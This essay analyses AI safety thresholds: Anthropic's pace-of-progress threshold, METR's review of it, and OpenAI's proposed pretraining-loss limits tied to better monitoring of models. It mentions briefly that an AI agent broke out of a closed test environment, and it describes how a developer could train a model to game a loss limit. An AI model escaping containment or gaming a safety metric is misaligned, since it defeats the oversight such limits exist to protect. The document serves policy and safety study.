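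Meeting the threshold only activates Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model or match its competitors. It doesn't oblige the company to stop developing models. The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength, so Anthropic could probably meet the threshold without having to delay a model.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

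Anthropic's October 2024 policy covered any model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. "Dramatically" meant fitting two average years of growth, based on the period from early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year. Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the annual factor, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. With a baseline of 15-fold a year (a fivefold rise in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency), the threshold would have been 225-fold.

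In February 2026 Anthropic was still asking its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was small and its questions were coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

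The July threshold covers AI that helps researchers without replacing them, because a doubling counts however much of the work people still do. The July wording is also more demanding than a comparison with average progress, since the fastest sustained rate in a period can't be lower than that period's average. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous risk report.

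A threshold based on pace doesn't loosen in the way a fixed number of operations does when methods improve. But it sets no limit on how capable models may become. A company that progresses at 1.9 times the old rate for two years makes nearly four years' worth of progress without meeting the threshold.

### Computing a slope ratio

To measure pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how it works. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

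score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A program estimates all these values together from a large table of results. Many cells in the table can be empty, because two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that did.

Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and adds Epoch AI's public data. Only a few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public ECI score. Outsiders can't recalculate AECI because they don't have the internal benchmarks.

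Anthropic then plots the scores of its best models against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

S(t) = S(τ) + b₁(t − τ) before τ, and S(t) = S(τ) + b₂(t − τ) after it.

The slope ratio is b₂/b₁. If scores rose 15 points a year before the break and 30 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

Epoch AI cautions that the ECI scale is arbitrary and that a score means nothing by itself, but says relative changes in slope show whether progress is faster or slower. When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 130 days, close to METR's January estimate of 131.

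Multiplying every score by ten leaves the slope ratio unchanged, but stretching only the upper part of the scale raises it, because recent models' scores move further apart while older models' scores stay the same. The ratio therefore depends on assumptions about how much harder the hardest benchmarks are, and those benchmarks have the least data.

### Choosing the reference period

Even with a perfect index, whether progress has doubled depends on which past years count as normal. According to Epoch AI, the best public ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. If the later rate is 14 points a year, the earlier one was about 7.4. A developer now improving at 20 points a year would be moving at more than twice the earlier rate but less than twice the later one.

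| Reference period | Past rate | Present rate divided by past rate | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two years before April 2024 | 7.4 points a year | 2.7 | Yes |
| The two years after April 2024 | 14 points a year | 1.4 | No |

Under Anthropic's wording, the second row applies, provided that the period counts as sustained and AI was not yet contributing much to research. This protects against a false alarm caused by an unusually slow baseline, but it requires someone to decide when AI began to contribute much. If the company sets that date too late, its baseline will include progress that AI had already accelerated. For example, if AI raises the rate from 15 points a year to 23 and then to 30, the final rate is 2 times the original but only 1.3 times the middle one.

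In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues compare the three companies' thresholds and propose that all developers use the same test, which is to measure progress, fit a baseline trend and look for a break in it. A break is easier to establish than a doubling because the data only have to show that the slope has changed, not by how much. The test could therefore give an earlier warning than Anthropic's threshold. It would also react to accelerations that weren't caused by AI doing research, such as the one that came with reasoning models in 2024, so a company would still have to investigate the cause.

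Either test takes time to produce a result. On Epoch AI's index, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends 4.4 points above its central estimate. A developer that suddenly doubled its pace from 14 points a year to 28 would need nearly four months to get that far above its old trend. By then it would have made almost eight months' worth of progress at its old rate. Anthropic's policy allows for this delay by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, although forecasts are easier to dispute.

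### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published two documents on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers while preparing to go public. During their visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

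Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half people worked full-time on the estimate. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

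According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline any of METR's requests for access, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where those conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of the key evidence was that the details could help other developers go faster.

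Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The table lists the estimates behind that judgement.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
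| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 95 percent interval excludes 1, so a test for a break in the trend would come out positive, but it is much less clear whether progress has doubled. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a two in five chance that the true ratio is at least 2. METR's overall judgement is slightly higher than the AECI estimate because it draws on other evidence, most of which readers can't check.

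METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The threshold, at least in Cotra's paraphrase, doesn't specify whose past progress is the baseline. A company could reasonably choose its own, since it is measuring the effect of its models on its own research. But the risk to the public depends on how fast the best models improve, whichever company trains them.

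METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It calls this figure a guess with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

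Staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish. The whole assessment is also better evidence about tasks with clear answers than about open-ended work. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration of 2024 may not have extended to tasks with hard-to-check answers.

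### Anthropic's own statements

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

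METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the other document of 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Anthropic's public wording was defensible because its central estimate was below 2. Still, someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was further from the threshold than it privately believed.

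The August report also seems to have used a different comparison from the policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the question as whether AI makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI. The July threshold instead depends on how today's pace compares with a past pace, and on what caused the change. The two measures can differ widely. If hiring and better data had raised the pace by half and AI had raised it by a third, progress would be twice as fast as before but only 1.33 times as fast as it would be without AI. The past pace can be measured, but the pace without AI has to be estimated, because nobody can observe research at Anthropic without AI.

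In early November, shortly before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is much stronger than its August statement, and Anthropic may even have conceded that it meets the condition on pace, because the policy covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Whether it has conceded this depends on how far in the future the expected progress can be, which Cotra's paraphrase doesn't specify.

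Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

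Outside evaluators have not usually been responsible for deciding whether Anthropic has met a threshold. In September METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate the company's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the November review, METR went further and judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, but the company's promises take effect only if Anthropic reaches that conclusion itself.

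### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Cotra thinks the threshold has been met. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her reading, METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast, which satisfies the policy's two conditions.

The central estimates fall slightly short of this. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15.3, and doubling that would take 30.6. The earlier rate is also an average over nineteen months, and the fastest sustained rate within them may have been higher. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. On the other hand, Anthropic's own trend, fitted through Claude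 Opus 4.6, was 13.6 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.1 if the scale has not changed since. The two baselines differ by less than 2 points a year, and the scores are far too uncertain to resolve that difference.

The condition on cause is ambiguous too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same result:

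2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

On these figures, Anthropic has not met the threshold if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but has met or very nearly met it if the total has to double with AI as the main cause. Cotra's paraphrase favours the second interpretation because it requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. This is also a low standard of proof, which is appropriate for an early warning.

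Cotra also works out how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Let g_C be the old growth rate of training compute and g_M the old growth rate of efficiency. If training compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to grow x times as fast, where

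x · g_M + g_C = 2(g_M + g_C), so x = 2 + g_C/g_M.

If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as efficiency did, x is between 2.5 and 3, which is the range Cotra gives. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labour from researchers and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to grow by a factor of x², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls, though the polls are weak evidence for it.

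If she is roughly right, AI transforms the work of individual researchers long before a company meets this threshold. Suppose compute and efficiency used to contribute equally to progress, and AI then quadruples researchers' effective labour. Efficiency would grow twice as fast, but overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. A regulator who wanted to know when AI began to matter for research would need a lower threshold than a doubling.

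### Rival explanations of the break

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, suggested after METR's report that the acceleration at Anthropic might have little to do with AI doing research. The public index shows that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, this turned out to be an acceleration at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and it has been fairly steady since.

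Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Anthropic could have made the same improvement in training a year later. The condition on pace might then still be met, but not the condition on cause. This explanation would also fit METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers, because the baseline would already include OpenAI's faster progress since 2024.

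METR partly agrees with this, since it attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to factors other than AI. Gains from reinforcement learning could have started the speed-up, and AI assistance could have taken over as those gains ran out. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking this, so the public can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's simpler explanation. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report preferred an explanation that Anthropic also redacted, noting only that it was a factor other than AI.

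In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) cites OpenAI's figures on its own research as another reason to doubt that AI has doubled progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of AI since July, and each contributor produces about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too if AI had doubled Anthropic's progress. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but available compute may limit the number of experiments while their quality improves.

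### A jump or a steeper slope

A third reading is that part of the apparent speedup was a sudden jump in scores. A trend fitted as two lines that meet at a point can't represent a jump, so any jump shows up as extra slope. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and scores rose 29 points in the year after the break. With no jump, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.9. If 5 of those points came all at once from a larger model, the remaining 24 give a ratio of 1.6. If 14 did, the ratio is 1 and the underlying pace has not changed.

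Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new family of models larger than Opus, is the obvious candidate for such a jump. By Anthropic's calculation, it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error. If AI assistance had been speeding up everything Anthropic built, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to score further above the trend.

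dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raises the ratio to 1.69. Neither figure meets the threshold. dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone, and guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

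METR is confident that training compute did not accelerate, which makes a jump harder to explain but doesn't rule one out. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the long-term trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. The Opus models have since improved even faster than the Mythos models, at 34.8 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic can now train them on the larger Mythos models' outputs. The Opus models can't keep up that pace, because they would soon overtake the Mythos models.

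Outsiders who can see only released models will tend to notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a single jump a valid reading of the public models alone, but the scores of newer internal models keep rising too steeply for that. Including those models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reported on 4 December that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. At 29 points a year, that gap is about three months of progress.

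A reply to Lifland's post describes the new score as on trend, which makes a single jump less likely but doesn't identify the cause of the steeper slope. If reinforcement learning caused it, scores should keep rising in a straight line or slow down as the method's gains run out. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the slope should get steeper as the models improve. Because AECI scores are noisy, distinguishing these explanations could take several more months of scores, and only Anthropic will have access to most of the relevant models at first.

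## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

Anthropic's threshold relies on benchmark scores, most of which outsiders can't see. A limit on pretraining loss would need no benchmark tasks. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers report their models' loss and build shared safety standards around it. Developers would agree on levels of loss and stop at each one until they could monitor their models well enough to continue. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit doesn't loosen when pretraining methods improve, but it is still loosened by better post-training, to which recent models owe much of their ability.

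### Limits that wait for better monitoring

Pachocki calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Lower loss means a better model, so each limit is a floor, and loosening it means agreeing on a lower number. Developers would promise not to go below the floor until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. For example, they might need a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

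Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

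Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic gave much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause alone.

Neither post states where the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. He is right for now, since no developer has to change anything yet. But a limit that loosens only when monitoring improves could hold for years if the milestone is hard to reach. Improved monitoring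 is also a better reason to loosen a requirement than a rival's larger training run, which moves a frontier-relative threshold.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether the labs have reached the milestone. This matters because a company with a better model ready to train would have a strong interest in judging its own monitoring good enough.

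### How to calculate the loss

A language model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token in a large body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

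L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, that token contributes 0.92 to the sum. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the average probability that each loss L implies, which is the geometric mean e^(−L).

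| Loss | Average probability of the right token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47 percent | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look tiny for such large changes in ability. Pachocki explains this by saying that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text. For example, understanding what a difficult program does helps to predict its next line. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who wanted to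 stop just short of a particular danger would therefore not know what limit to set.

The figure also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model's average loss on them is 0.90, for a total loss of 270. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00, so it looks worse than GPT-3.5 even though it is as good as GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that its graph may not correct for this.

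### A fixed limit when methods improve

A compute threshold loosens because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Loss already includes this learning. In a simplified form of the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted,

L = E + k / C^γ,

where C is effective compute, E is the floor that would remain however good the model was, and k and γ are constants. Holding L fixed also holds C fixed. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the training compute a developer can use without going below the limit falls to a third of its former level each year. A limit that allows 10^25 FLOP at the start allows 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, and nobody has to estimate the efficiency gain or amend the text.

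Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a small AI company, matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-3, and cost about $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, which predicted text better than every open base model available. Magic estimates that the usual methods would have cost more than $100 million. Even the larger run used only about a sixth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and a sixtieth of that needed to reach the American one. A limit on pretraining loss would treat Magic's first model and DeepSeek's alike, because it depends on how well a model predicts text and not on how much compute was used to train it.

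A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute for this reason, since efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Loss is also practical to monitor, because a developer can measure it repeatedly during training and stop before reaching the limit.

The floor E is harder to deal with. Pachocki lists it among the challenges because nobody knows how low loss can go. Labs could therefore agree to loosen the limit without knowing how much more effective compute they were allowing. Suppose that γ is 0.15, roughly what published scaling laws imply, and that the labs loosen the limit from 0.76 to 0.68. If E is 0.60, this halves the distance to the floor, and reaching the new limit takes about 100 times as much effective compute. If E is 0.30, it takes only 3.6 times as much. With effective compute growing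 15-fold a year, the change would allow twenty months of progress in the first case and less than six in the second.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. From the equation above, one would expect the decline to slow instead, because each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

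Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A limit of 0.70 could therefore seem far off to negotiators but start to restrict OpenAI before they had agreed on how to enforce it.

The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration. METR puts the range at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The old trend was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 in the roughly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at the old trend's 0.022 a year. It then hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the baseline started with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, the old rate would be close to zero and the ratio could be almost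 any large number.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks ordinary delays explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods its researchers had accumulated, and used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for a larger run, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

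The loss figures fit this account fairly well. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Part of the 2026 decline therefore only brought loss back to a level that OpenAI had already reached at greater expense. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026, when it reached 0.76. That rate may be closer to the real pace of OpenAI's pretraining research than either 0.022 or 0.156.

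AI may also have done some of the work. OpenAI thinks there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", comparable to the recent one in mathematics. But that is a forecast about next year, so it isn't evidence that AI caused this year's acceleration. Raschka would like to see a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would show whether OpenAI's recent models used more compute or made better use of it, though not whether people or AI found the better methods.

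Some of the break could be a measurement artefact. If OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer, later models look worse than they are, which makes the years before 2026 look flatter and the break sharper. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. He has also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at much else.

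Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, is a partial check on gw's account. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's account, because a company with no backlog should show a smaller break in its trend. But the account is specific to OpenAI and doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared to tell which has the better base model.

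### Why capability indices show no such break

If models suddenly became much better at prediction, one would expect their test scores to rise faster too. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at the corresponding time. Both indices changed slope on other dates, which are listed in the table and come from nostalgebraist.

| Developer | ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast | Loss began to fall faster |
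|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | 2026, less clearly |

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token, but models also differ in how effectively they use many tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes, because the indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models have differed over the years in how much they gained from better prediction and from better use of tokens. Techkoll notes that the researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that goes through less review than METR's reports.

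Suppose, for illustration, that before 2026 an index rose 14 points a year, 1 from better prediction and 13 from better use of long outputs. If prediction then improves seven times as fast, it contributes 7 points, and the total stays at 14 only if the other contribution drops to 7, as the hypothesis requires. Such an exact offset would be a rather convenient coincidence, though OpenAI may have shifted people and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining. The other possibility is that the loss contributes so little to the index that even a sevenfold increase in its contribution is too small to distinguish from noise.

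An older result supports the first half of the hypothesis. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so long outputs and repeated trials help less. Epoch AI also notes that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. METR could test the second half by looking for a break in the trend in 2026 on benchmarks that require models to answer immediately. If better prediction has made models more capable, the effect should be easiest to see on those benchmarks.

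### How much a limit would slow progress

A fixed loss limit stops only one source of progress. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would remain. It covers every open-weight reasoning model with an ECI score and a base model that anyone can download and measure, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on the machine. The 19 models studied have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

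Ivanov measured each base model's loss on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it, and Ivanov corrected for the differences between tokenizers. A linear regression then related three quantities:

ECI = a + b × L + c × t,

where L is the base model's loss and t is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient c is the number of points that models gain each year when loss stays the same. It came to 6.9, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

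For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open-weight models of the reasoning era. The best scores rose 13.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Dividing one rate by the other gives

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52 percent,

with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The choice of text hardly changed the result, which suggests that Ord's worry about code matters little, at least for open models. Some stronger changes, such as using models from only one lab, moved the estimate more, but 52 percent stayed within the margin of error each time.

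If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the rate of progress. Under a two-year limit, models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Without the limit, they would gain those 14 points in just over a year, so the limit would give society about an extra year, or between 6 and 16 months across Ivanov's interval. Since METR's time horizons double with about every 5 points, they would still grow about 2.6-fold a year under the limit.

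Ivanov describes a halving as the most that a limit could achieve, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more money, chips and researchers into post-training. Gains at constant loss would then come faster than they did when developers could also improve their base models. Ivanov notes that this doesn't make the limit a bad idea, since a halving may be the right amount of slowdown.

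A limit may do more than this, though. Post-training may need better base models to keep producing gains, in which case the rate of progress under a limit would start at 52 percent of normal and then fall. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much post-training depends on better base models. They think present base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research better than any person. That AI could then build still more capable models without going below the limit.

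Unlike the leading companies, developers of open models can also distil stronger closed models, which raises ECI scores without improving the base model. These gains would run out if the closed models stopped improving, so the coefficient c probably includes some progress that a limit on the leading companies would prevent.

However, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Had OpenAI agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, it would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could probably have built most of its other models on schedule. The limit would not have seriously constrained it until 2026. Reasoning models were an unusually large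 advance that may not be repeated, but the limit would have missed the most important development of its period, so it needs to be combined with another measure.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds for the company. He welcomes OpenAI's openness and offers to work on shared measures. He wants these measures to help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

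Kaplan's first objection is based on Anthropic's experience. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised its models' capabilities, including their ECI scores, but left their loss almost unchanged. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. This is consistent with OpenAI's history and with Pachocki's list of challenges, which includes advances outside pretraining. Pachocki's proposal also allows for "other measurements", so Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone.

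His point about incentives is more serious, because a limit could make matters worse even if every lab obeyed it. A base model learns to predict what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, which it may do in ways its developers didn't intend. If labs can improve their models only through reinforcement learning, they will use more of it. Models at a given level of ability would then be harder to trust, even though the limit was meant to give monitoring time to catch up.

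Gaming is easy to illustrate. Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov both mention a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token that contains one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70, and its developer trains it to give one token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion. Each of these tokens contributes 20.7 to the sum, and the average rises to

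0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.90,

slightly better than GPT-4. A little further training could then undo the damage.

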